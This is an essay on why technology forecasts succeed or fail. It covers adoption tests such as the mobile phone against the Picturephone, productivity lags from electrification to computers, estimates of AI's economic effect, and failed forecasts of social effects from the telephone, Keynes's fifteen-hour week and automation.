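*Small, repeatable units* help to explain why some technologies get cheaper and others don't. Wilson, Grubler, Bento and colleagues (2020), in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization*, compared energy technologies of very different unit sizes and found that those with smaller, cheaper units tended to spread faster, have higher learning rates and carry less risk for investors. A manufacturer of solar panels can change the design and see the result within months, and a bad batch costs little, while the builder of a power station may wait ten years to learn from a mistake. This is a correlation, and other differences may explain part of it, such as small units being easier to get permission for.

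Operators could build even a huge cellular network in stages, spending money as customers signed up instead of committing it all upfront based on a forecast. AT&T's Chicago trial covered 3,000 square miles with only ten base stations. As customers arrived, an operator could split each cell into cells with a quarter of the area, which quadrupled the network's capacity. Three rounds of splitting would reduce the cell radius from 8 miles to 1 mile and let the network carry 64 times as many calls. Frenkiel found that operators didn't have to split every cell at once, because they could add a few small cells where traffic was heaviest. In simulations, this cut the average number of cells in a growing system by more than half.

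*Existing infrastructure* saves time and money. Many solar panels feed into a grid built for coal and gas. Mobile phones needed new masts, but these connected to a telephone network that already reached nearly every American home and office.

That connection also gave the phone *value to a lone user*. The first mobile subscriber in Chicago could call any telephone in the world, and on the day the service opened one caller rang Alexander Graham Bell's grandson in Germany. The first owner of a solar panel likewise gets electricity whether or not the neighbours have one. *Network effects*, in which each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, can slow adoption at the start and speed it up later. Unlike the mobile phone, the Picturephone depended on them from its first day. New mobile subscribers did help existing ones in one way, by sharing the cost of expensive base stations.

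*Policy* both slowed and helped the spread of phones. Regulation delayed the American service by several years, and then the FCC licensed two competing companies in each area. Competition between them was mild. Sheth and Sisodia cite a 1993 finding by Congress's audit office that the two charged almost the same prices in at least two-thirds of areas. Even so, the number of subscribers grew by 46 per cent that year. For solar power, subsidies created buyers when panels were too expensive to sell without them, and the extra production helped to bring the cost down, so a temporary policy could have a lasting effect.

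Finally, people found *uses that the forecasters had not considered*. In 1980 the industry expected most mobile phones to be in cars. The Bell Labs engineers had callers enter the whole number before pressing "send", mainly so that drivers would not have to rush and channels would not sit idle during dialling. Frenkiel points out that, with a little more work, the same idea later made text messaging possible. A survey of motorists could not have measured demand for text messaging. The basic Bass model treats the number of eventual adopters as fixed, but new uses and lower prices both raise it.

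### A test to apply beforehand

Most of these causes are visible before a technology takes off. The table lists them as five questions, with answers for the mobile phone at the end of 1983 and for the Picturephone in mid-1971, about a year after it went on sale.

| Question | Mobile phone, 1983 | Picturephone, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it worth having if nobody else buys one? | Yes, it can call any telephone | No, it can show only other subscribers |
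| Does it use infrastructure that exists? | Partly: the telephone network, but not the masts | Partly: one call takes the capacity of hundreds of voice calls |
| Can suppliers expand in small steps? | Yes, one cell at a time | Partly: sets are small, but long-distance links are not |
| Is the price likely to fall severalfold with volume? | Yes for the handset, which is mostly electronics | Doubtful while transmission is so expensive |
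| Are customers arriving faster than the seller expected? | Yes, half the first year's forecast in a week | No, 38 sets at launch and 33 a year later |

The mobile phone passes four questions and half of another, while the Picturephone passes none outright. In 1983 this would have given forecasters good reason to doubt any prediction that only 1 or 2 per cent of Americans would ever subscribe to mobile service, but it would not have led them to a figure close to 110 million. The questions also have an unfair advantage here because they were drawn from cases whose outcomes are known. A proper trial would apply them to technologies chosen without looking at how they turned out.

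Mobile internet phones of around 2000 show how easily a forecaster could get the answers wrong. The phones used existing networks, came in small units and were getting cheaper. The Spectator (2000) nevertheless called them a disaster because the screens were tiny, the connection was four or five times slower than at home, and there was hardly anything to look at, since websites had to be rewritten for them. Someone who tried one for an afternoon would have answered "no" to the first question, though someone judging from the specifications might well have answered "yes", assuming that the websites would come. The websites did come, but for later phones with better screens and faster connections.

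The test is least useful for predicting timing. Solar panels in 1976 were small, useful to a lone owner and likely to get cheaper with volume, but they cost about $100 per watt in 2019 money. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, cumulative production had to double 20.6 times for the price to fall to $1. That would take 42 years if cumulative production grew by 40 per cent a year, and 78 years if it grew by 20 per cent. It actually took about 36 years. A forecaster in 1976 could have answered every question in the table correctly and still have had to guess the growth rate, which an adoption forecast is supposed to predict.

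## Why wide use can take years to raise output

A technology can be widely used and still have little visible effect on national output. Economists usually look for the effect in *productivity*, which is how much a country produces from a given amount of inputs. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital together, so it rises when a country produces more without extra work or equipment.

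### The electric motor

The best-known account of such a delay is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric power. American factories probably began to drive machines with electricity in 1883. But David pointed out that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach 50 per cent.

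Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) is the main source for what happened inside the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

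At first, owners put a motor where the engine had been. In 1895, a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing on the factory floor had changed.

Some owners then gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, an arrangement called group drive, so they could switch off idle departments. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even the largest of these savings cut total costs by less than 1 per cent.

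The big gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, run cranes above them, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. At an engineering meeting in 1901, a professor summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. (These were early users with good news to report, so the typical gain may have been smaller.)

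The productivity figures reflected little of this until the 1920s. The table combines the electric share of factory power with changes in productivity calculated from Devine's figures. The 1919 share comes from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

| Year | Electric share of factory power (%) | Change in output per hour over the previous ten years (%) | Change in output per unit of capital over the previous ten years (%) |
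|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5 | +15 | −10 |
| 1909 | 25 | +14 | −15 |
| 1919 | just over 50 | +12 | −18 |
| 1929 | 78 | +72 | +52 |

David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to old factories that still worked. An owner with a serviceable steam plant would have lost money by scrapping it, so many owners added motors to the old layout. Power from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s let firms build new plants around unit drive. After some three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year, manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 broad industry groups.

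A change that wide suggests a common cause, but electricity was not the only possible one. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour more carefully, whatever powered their machines. Earlier studies cited in *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) attribute between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing TFP in the 1920s to electricity.

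The table also shows that electricity was not in wide use for most of this period. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until around 1919, and productivity surged within the next ten years. Most of the forty-year wait was therefore for electricity to spread, and higher output followed fairly soon after it was in wide use.

More recent research has also questioned whether factories were slow to reorganise. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that used a lot of energy with industries that used little, in counties near hydroelectric plants and far from them. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, productivity in the energy-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900. Factories there also changed their mix of workers and equipment within about ten years of getting electricity. When the researchers compared industries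 without regard to location, the long delay reappeared. They attribute the delay to the fact that cheap power did not travel far, so electricity was not yet worth buying for most factories.

Damron's records of individual factories in North Carolina support the point about cheap power. Electricity powered 5 per cent of the state's cotton mills in 1905 and 83 per cent in 1926, and mills that switched became more productive than those that did not. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to switch. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships or sole owners, probably because they could raise the money, and factories with water power switched less readily than those with steam. Scarce finance and old equipment therefore also held some owners back, as David and Wright's account suggests. An observer in 1905 who looked only at national figures would have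 missed the gains near the dams, which were the best available evidence of what cheap electricity would do elsewhere.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This puzzle became known as the Solow paradox. David offered the history of the electric motor as an explanation, and implied that the gains from computers would come once firms had reorganised around them.

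For some years he seemed to be right. US output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the first half of the 1990s and by about 2.8 per cent from 1995 to 2004. Part of the revival came from making computers rather than using them, because TFP in the computer-making industry was growing extraordinarily fast, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1999 David and Wright saw signs of a longer phase of rapid growth ahead. But from 2005 to 2015 US output per hour grew by only about 1.3 per cent a year. Growth also slowed elsewhere. In a 2022 talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson reported that it had slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries.

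Comparing computers with the electric motor thus correctly predicted that computers would raise productivity growth, but it was a poor guide to how long the faster growth would last. After the surge of the 1920s, US productivity grew quickly into the 1970s, while the faster growth that came with computers lasted about nine years.

### The productivity J-curve

One explanation for weak productivity figures is that firms adopting a new technology invest heavily in things that statisticians do not count. Suppose a firm takes ten of its hundred staff off production for a year to redesign its work around new software. Measured productivity falls because the firm produces less in the same number of hours, although the ten people are building something valuable. When the redesign later raises sales, statisticians count the whole increase as a productivity gain, although part of it is a return on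 the earlier work.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in a paper also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned this idea into a model. Its main result is roughly

$$g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{measured}}\approx u\,g_U-n\,g_N$$

where $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{measured}}$ are true and measured TFP growth. Unmeasured investment is worth a share $u$ of measured output and grows at rate $g_U$. The stock of unmeasured capital that it has built up contributes a share $n$ and grows at rate $g_N$.

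Suppose, using invented numbers, that early on $u$ is 2 per cent and growing by 25 per cent a year, while $n$ is 1 per cent and growing by 10 per cent. Measured growth is then too low by $0.5-0.1=0.4$ percentage points a year. Later, suppose $u$ is 4 per cent and growing by 2 per cent, while $n$ is 6 per cent and growing by 5 per cent. Measured growth is then too high by about 0.2 points. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level at first and later catches up, which gives the J shape.

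Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that correcting for computer hardware and software put US TFP 15.9 per cent above the official level by the end of 2017. This gap does not explain the slowdown. Their 2018 working paper put it at 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004, so most of it had opened before growth slowed. From 2004 to 2017 the correction adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while the growth of output per hour had dropped by about 1.5 points. The gap was still widening in 2017, so hardware and software combined had not yet reached the later phase, in which official figures overstate growth.

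The size of the unmeasured investment is uncertain too, because economists have to infer it from the stock-market value of firms that buy computers. If investors overprice those firms, the estimate is too high. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same effect for AI, and called it small but growing.

The J-curve is easy to misuse in forecasting. It predicts weak productivity growth after heavy spending in a useful technology's early years, but a technology of little use would produce the same pattern. Weak early figures are therefore neither proof of failure nor a sign of success.

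### Output that GDP misses

The gains may also exist but be missing from the statistics. GDP counts goods and services mostly at the price people pay, so a free service adds almost nothing beyond the advertising it carries. A three-minute Picturephone call in 1964 added at least $16 to GDP, whereas a better video call today may add nothing. If people switch from a paid product to a free one, GDP can fall even as they become better off.

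The output of services is hard to measure even when customers pay for them. Issues in Science and Technology notes that firms' computer investment was concentrated in services, but the clear productivity gains were in manufacturing, where output is easier to count. If computers helped both sectors about equally, official figures missed much of the benefit.

This objection is right about the level of output, but it does not easily explain the slowdown after 2004. Had US output per hour kept growing at 2.8 per cent a year instead of 1.3, it would have been about 17 per cent higher after eleven years. GDP already missed some free services in 2004, so to explain this gap, the value it misses would need to have risen by about 17 per cent of GDP by 2015. In 2017 Syverson examined published estimates of the value of free services and found them far too small to fill the gap. He also found that productivity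 had not slowed more in the countries that used digital technology most.

### Bottlenecks

Even a perfectly measured gain can be small if a technology speeds up only part of the work, as scan-reading software does for radiologists. If a share $s$ of working time becomes $k$ times as fast and the rest does not change, output per hour is multiplied by

$$G=\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

If 40 per cent of the work becomes ten times faster, $G=1/(0.6+0.04)=1.5625$, so output per hour rises by about 56 per cent. Even if that 40 per cent took no time, output per hour would rise by only 67 per cent. The unimproved work has become a *bottleneck*, a step that limits the gain from improving the others. The next table keeps $k$ at 10 and varies the share of work that becomes faster.

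| Share of work made ten times faster | Output per hour (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.6 |
| 60% | 2.2 |
| 80% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 5.3 |
| 100% | 10 |

Nearly half of the final level comes with the last tenth of the work. Someone who saw the share rise steadily and extended the early gains in a straight line would therefore greatly underestimate that level.

The formula assumes that every unit of output needs the same mix of tasks. That assumption suits a hospital, which can't replace nurses with more scan readings, but across a whole economy people can buy more of whatever has become cheaper. If they keep spending the same share of their money on each kind of product, making 40 per cent of the economy ten times as productive multiplies output by $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5. Two forecasters who agree about what a technology can do may therefore expect output to rise by 56 per cent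 or by 151 per cent, depending on how easily they think people can substitute one product for another.

### The railroads

The economic historian Robert Fogel applied similar reasoning to a technology that almost everyone thought indispensable. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) he asked how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same freight by river, canal and wagon. He called the difference the *social saving*:

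$$\text{social saving}=(\text{cost per ton without railroads}-\text{cost per ton with them})\times\text{tons carried}.$$

Robert Fogel concluded that the resources the US saved in 1890 by having railroads came to less than 5 per cent of national income. The US economy grew by about 3.8 per cent a year in the 1890s, according to Devine's figures, so without railroads it would have reached its 1890 size perhaps sixteen months late.

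Fogel thought his method overstated the loss, since people would have shipped less if transport had cost more. His critics thought it left out too much, because canals might have become congested and raised their charges, and because he concentrated on freight, especially farm goods. David argued in 1969 that cheap transport also let firms grow large enough to produce more cheaply, a gain that does not appear in the freight bill.

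Later studies with better maps have supported both sides. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) measured how railroads connected each county to its markets, and estimated that losing them would have cost farmland owners about 3.2 per cent of national income, close to Fogel's view. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, looked at manufacturing and found a much larger loss, roughly a quarter of the economy's productivity. Many productive factories had been too small, for reasons such as scarce credit, and better access to markets let them expand. Multiplying tons by the cost saved per ton misses this gain, because it assumes that labour and capital were already in the right places.

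### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a calculation of the same kind for AI in 2024. For small changes, a result known as Hulten's theorem says that the gain in TFP is the affected share of the economy times the average cost saving in that share. In the published version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the numbers multiply out as

$$0.199\times0.23\times0.144\approx0.0066.$$

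Acemoglu estimated that about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, by value, are exposed to AI, and that firms could profitably hand over 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of the economy. In those tasks AI cuts total cost by 14.4 per cent, because it saves about 27 per cent of labour costs and labour makes up a little over half of the total. Total factor productivity would therefore be 0.66 per cent higher after ten years. (Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted a draft that had 0.71 per cent.) Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments behind it covered tasks that are easy to learn and check.

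The multiplication is hard to fault, but the inputs are open to doubt. The estimate of labour saved came from experiments with AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and the 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, which does quite different work from a chatbot. With invented inputs of 40 per cent of tasks affected, 60 per cent of those worth automating and a 30 per cent saving, the same formula would give 7.2 per cent, eleven times as much.

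*Contra Acemoglu on AI* raises a more basic objection, that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. His formula fixes the set of affected tasks in advance and excludes new products and faster scientific research, so it is of little use to someone who expects AI to matter mainly through research. Acemoglu's best defence is that his estimate covers a limited period, and new products and discoveries also take years to spread.

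Economists who later used the same approach with newer inputs mostly got larger estimates. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and by nearly 3 per cent by 2055. In an OECD study from the same year, Filippucci and colleagues estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed large economies, such as the United States. Over ten years, that adds up to between 4 and 14 per cent. Labour productivity normally rises more than TFP because firms also invest more, but this explains only a small part of the difference from Acemoglu's figure.

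The AI company Anthropic published a higher estimate in November 2025. It had its own model, Claude, judge how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, and calculated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth if everyone adopted them within a decade. Anthropic sells Claude, and its calculation left out the time people spend checking the answers outside the conversation. In January 2026 Anthropic allowed for tasks at which Claude fails, and the estimate fell to about 1 point a year. All these estimates cover about the next ten years or more, so nobody can check them properly before the mid-2030s.

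## Why social effects are hard to foresee

Even a correct forecast of output does not show how people will respond. They might work less, buy more or move elsewhere, and these choices depend on much besides the technology. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied how well people had predicted the telephone's social effects.

### The telephone

Pool and his colleagues collected forecasts about the telephone made between 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented it, and the Second World War. They looked at writing by the people who built the telephone system and by journalists, historians and sociologists. They then compared the forecasts with what had happened and asked who had made the good ones.

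People expected the telephone to spread democracy and peace, let workers leave the cities, take business from the post office and spoil the art of writing, according to a list Elon University drew from Pool's book. They also expected it to help both the police and criminals. A single success rate for forecasts like these would mean little, because opposite forecasts could both come true. The telephone gave people more privacy by letting them settle their affairs without a visitor in the house, but it also let operators and neighbours on a shared line listen in.

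Pool found the same pattern in cities. The telephone helped cities spread out by letting managers live and work far from their factories. It also helped companies put thousands of clerks in one skyscraper, where messengers would otherwise have filled the lifts.

Pool judged that the best forecasters combined technical analysis with market analysis. In March 1878, when the first commercial telephone exchange was two months old, Bell wrote to investors about wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them. He expected lines between cities to follow. To persuade investors, he had to consider who would pay for the service as well as whether it would work. Technical knowledge alone was a poorer guide. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, Elisha Gray, who nearly beat Bell to the patent, wrote in 1875 that the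 talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present".

Journalists and reformers, rather than telephone engineers or experts on policing, forecast that the telephone would defeat crime. Pool was more troubled that historians, social scientists and journalists had made so few significant forecasts of the telephone's social effects.

His finding about who forecast well needs qualifying, because Bell and his partners went on to build the system Bell had described. Their forecast was partly a plan, and an outsider with equally good judgement could not have made it come true. Sir William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, also knew both the equipment and the market. He said in 1878 that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. Britain did adopt telephones much more slowly, with fewer than two per hundred people in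 1914 against nearly ten in the United States. But the Post Office ran the telegraph and had reason to hold back a competitor, so it helped make Preece's forecast come true.

Telephone companies also failed to foresee that socializing would be one of the telephone's main uses. The sociologist Claude Fischer found in *America Calling* (1992) that American companies sold the telephone for business and household errands, and for decades regarded chatting as a nuisance. They did not advertise it for keeping in touch with friends and family until the 1920s. By 1926 Americans were making 70 million calls a day, up from fewer than 8 million in 1900, according to NCpedia's *Primary Source*.

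John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, forecast both telephone technology and its social effects. In 1891 he correctly called wireless telephony "one of the interesting possibilities". He also wrote that a world telephone system would require all peoples to share a language, or at least understand one another's, and would join them in peaceful brotherhood. The world built the telephone system, but peaceful brotherhood did not follow. One man's record proves little, but since Carty made both forecasts, a difference in technical knowledge can't explain why only one was right.

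### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He assumed no important wars and no important growth in population. He also thought people would share out the little work still needed, perhaps in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

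The first forecast has held up well, although the Second World War and population growth violated its two assumptions. By 2023 average income per person, after inflation, was about seven times its 1930 level in the United States and more than four times in Britain. The second forecast was far off. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average American worked about 1,800 hours in 2023, or 35 hours a week averaged over the whole year, including holidays. The average British worker worked about 1,520 hours, or 29 a week.

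The two forecasts are harder to meet together because shorter hours mean that each hour must produce more. If the working week in 1930 was about 45 hours, cutting it to 15 while raising living standards four- to eightfold requires output per hour to rise 12- to 24-fold. That means growth of 2.5 to 3.2 per cent a year for a century, compared with 1.4 to 2.1 per cent if hours stayed the same.

But slow productivity growth is not the main reason Americans work long hours. If they worked 15 hours a week instead of 35, at the same output per hour, their average income would still be about three times its 1930 level ($7\times15/35$). They could afford something close to the life Keynes described, but they mostly chose higher incomes, or had no real choice.

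Economists disagree about why. Several contributors to *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), a collection edited by Lorenzo Pecchi and Gustavo Piga, blame his view of human wants. Keynes knew that people want some things to outdo others, but he thought their remaining needs would soon be met. Since then people have found many new things to want, such as air travel, television and treatments for diseases that were untreatable in 1930. Higher pay also lets people afford more time off, but it raises the income they lose by taking it.

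Benjamin Friedman (2017), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, puts more weight on inequality. Average income grew as Keynes expected, but a typical family's income has grown more slowly, so most people never became rich enough to cut their hours. This fits the United States since the 1970s but doesn't explain the quarter-century after the Second World War, when the typical American family's income roughly doubled and the full-time week stayed at about 40 hours.

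Law and custom probably matter too. Since 1940, American law has required overtime pay for many workers after 40 hours a week, and an employer who pays for health insurance for each worker saves money by hiring one full-time worker instead of two part-timers. German workers averaged about 1,340 hours in 2023, a quarter fewer than Americans, though they had much the same technology. Someone who had known in 1930 exactly what technology would be available in 2023 could not have deduced either country's working hours from it.

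### Machines and jobs

Keynes's essay also popularised the phrase "technological unemployment", for what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, warning that it would not be temporary. They argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines could produce almost without limit, using less and less human labour. They concluded that jobs would no longer be a workable way to distribute income, so the government should guarantee everyone an income.

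Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that year. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general, and attributed the high unemployment of the previous decade mainly to weak demand. The commission still took the harm to displaced workers seriously, and recommended a minimum income, as well as public jobs for people who could find no other work.

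The commission was right about the years that followed. Unemployment fell from 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, and the number of Americans in work rose from 69 million to 99 million by 1980. However, a tax cut and the Vietnam War were both raising demand for labour in the late 1960s, which made those years an easier test of the commission's view.

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Unusually in this debate, he also expected full employment to continue. He was roughly right about jobs, but the machines he described were never built, so the outcome does not test his argument that people would still have had work alongside them.

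Cash machines are the usual example of automation that did not eliminate an occupation. In *Learning by Doing* (2015), the economist James Bessen reports that the average urban bank branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks competed by opening more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling.

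As with radiologists, growth in demand can offset the labour saved. If each branch needs a share $r$ less labour, the number of branches must be multiplied by $1/(1-r)$ to keep employment the same. With $r=0.35$, banks needed 54 per cent more branches to keep the same number of tellers. They opened 43 per cent more, so urban branches would have ended up with about 7 per cent fewer tellers. But the number of tellers nationwide held steady or rose slightly, so banks outside this comparison probably made up the difference. Cash machines were also only partly responsible for the new branches, because a 1994 federal law made it much easier for banks to open branches in other states.

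The number of tellers has since fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 600,000 in 2008 and 364,000 in 2022, as customers moved to banking by phone and computer and banks closed branches. A forecaster who said in 1970 that machines would replace bank tellers would have looked wrong for almost forty years and then begun to look right, largely because of phones and computers rather than cash machines.

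Bessen's longer history of weaving shows how much demand can grow when a product becomes cheaper. Over the nineteenth century, machines took over about 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Output had to grow fiftyfold just to keep the weavers employed, and in the United States it grew by more than that because people bought far more cloth once it was cheap. Bessen argues that demand responds less to lower prices once people have as much of a product as they want, so the same improvement can add jobs early in an industry's life and remove them later.

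### The 47 per cent

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. Many newspapers and politicians took this to mean that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within twenty years.

Frey and Osborne had instead estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those answers, using nine features of the work such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to all 702. They called the risk high if the probability was above 0.7.

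This is a *capability forecast*. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. They added to the confusion by using the word "risk", which sounds like the risk of losing a job, and by suggesting that the high-risk occupations might be automatable within "a decade or two". US payroll employment grew from about 136 million in 2013 to 156 million in 2023. This growth refutes the newspapers' version of the forecast but has no bearing on the original claim about which jobs could be automated.

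The 47 per cent figure is the share of employment that Frey and Osborne put at high risk (a probability above 0.7), not the share of jobs that computers should be able to take over. They put another 19 per cent at medium risk (0.3 to 0.7) and 33 per cent at low risk (below 0.3). If their probabilities were exactly right, the expected share of jobs that computers could take over would be between 39 per cent ($0.47\times0.7+0.19\times0.3$) and about 70 per cent.

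The estimate also depends on treating an occupation as a single unit. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in a working paper for the OECD, used survey data on individual workers' tasks and put only 9 per cent of American jobs at high risk. People with the same job title often do different work, and most of them do something that is hard to automate. Both figures estimate only what technology could do, so they differ fivefold even before accounting for adoption or the demand for labour.

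### Calls and journeys

Forecasters have made a similar mistake about travel for more than a century. *Failed technology futures* (Geels and Smit, 2000) reviews old predictions that telecommunication would cut traffic because people would work, shop and hold meetings from home.

Geels and Smit found that forecasters usually assumed a new technology would simply replace the old activity and leave everything else unchanged. In practice people often kept the old activity and added the new one. A call might replace one meeting but also help start a business relationship that led to several more meetings. Forecasters also reduced an activity to its most obvious purpose. Many people go to the shops for company or to get out of the house as well as to buy things, but a forecaster who considers only the buying will expect home delivery to end shopping trips.

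Geels and Smit also suggested that some of the optimism was deliberate. Promoters of a new technology need money and attention, and bold promises attract both. Published forecasts may therefore reflect what people found it useful to claim rather than what they expected.

Americans drove about 1.1 trillion miles in 1970 and 3.3 trillion in 2019, or roughly 5,400 and 9,900 miles per person. These totals don't isolate the effect of telecommunication, because car ownership, suburbs and the number of working women also grew. The pandemic was a sharper test. According to surveys by Barrero, Bloom and Davis, Americans did about 7 per cent of their paid working days at home in 2019 and about 28 per cent in 2023. Yet they drove about as many miles in 2023 as in 2019. Some commuters had previously gone by train, so keeping them at home did not take cars off the road. Total driving might otherwise have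 grown, so working from home may still have saved some miles, but it clearly did not reduce traffic in proportion to the commutes that people gave up.

### How people respond

Many wrong forecasts start from a calculation that would be correct if nobody changed their behaviour. In 1877 Richard Gatling wrote that his rapid-firing gun would let one man do the battle duty of a hundred, and so largely remove the need for big armies. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* lists this among failed predictions. An army that wanted only a fixed amount of firepower could have sent most of its soldiers home, but its enemies could buy the same gun. Within forty years governments had put tens of millions of men into uniform.

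Postal services twice did better than such a calculation would suggest. Despite the predictions that the telephone would take its business, the US mail grew from 7 billion items in 1900 to 45 billion in 1950. Caslon Analytics also says, without giving a source, that Congress's audit office forecast in 1981 that electronic mail would put two-thirds of postal workers out of work by 2000. The Postal Service had more career staff in 2000 than in 1981 and handled nearly twice as much mail, partly because computers had made it cheap to print bills and advertisements in bulk. Mail volume peaked in 2006 and had fallen by almost half by 2024. As with the tellers, the new technology first increased the old activity and later replaced much of it.

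An effect can also depend on a chain of earlier effects. In 1946 the sociologist William Ogburn published *The Social Effects of Aviation*, which covered 21 areas of life, from religion to farming. He predicted that aviation would slightly reduce the number of births. Families had postponed having children to pay for a car, he reasoned, so some would do the same to pay for an aircraft. For this to come true, aircraft had to become something that ordinary families bought, the families had to save for them by having fewer children, and the effect had to be large enough to notice. The first step failed. (The number of births in the United States then rose steeply for a decade, for reasons that had nothing to do with aircraft.)

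Forecasters may also change the outcome by publishing the forecast. Anderson points out in *Why Predictions Matter* that many people who try to foresee a new technology's consequences hope to help society make better choices. If they succeed, the predicted harm may never occur. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks a harm has a 60 per cent chance of happening if nobody acts, and that a warning has an even chance of leading to action that prevents it. The chance of the harm is then 30 per cent, so the forecaster could be right to warn people even though the harm will probably not happen.

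The "millennium bug" shows how hard it is to judge such a warning afterwards. In the 1990s engineers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Countries that spent much less also had few failures. This suggests the danger was exaggerated, but those countries used a lot of software that others had already repaired.

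### Whether effects only look harder

Forecasts about machines can be just as vague as forecasts about effects, so vague wording alone may not explain why forecasts about effects do badly. Nobody can say whether the telephone "brought people closer together", for example, so a strict judge will mark that forecast as a failure and a generous one as a success. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives vagueness as one of the main reasons why we can learn so little from old forecasts, and its examples include vague forecasts about machines. The table puts two of these beside two forecasts about effects.

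| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Capability or availability | A named satellite system will relay data at gigabit rates by 2000 (1975) | Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988 (1964) |
| Effect | Some people will work fifteen hours a week by 2030 because machines have made them rich | The telephone will bring people closer together |

Keynes's forecast about working hours and the forecasts that telecommunication would reduce traffic concerned things that can be counted, so vague wording can't explain why they failed. But if Americans had driven less in 2019 than in 1970, someone judging the traffic forecasts would still have had to decide whether telecommunication was the reason.

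The sceptic also has a stronger argument. Etheredge (1997), in *What Next?*, recalls Pool's remark about an analyst who faces three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The analyst should predict the third but also expect that prediction to be wrong, because the other two have a combined probability of 0.6. Even a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would be right only 40 per cent of the time. A machine either works by a certain date or doesn't, while its effects may take many forms. Forecasts of effects could therefore have a lower success rate even if people judged both equally well. This may explain part of the gap that Wise found.

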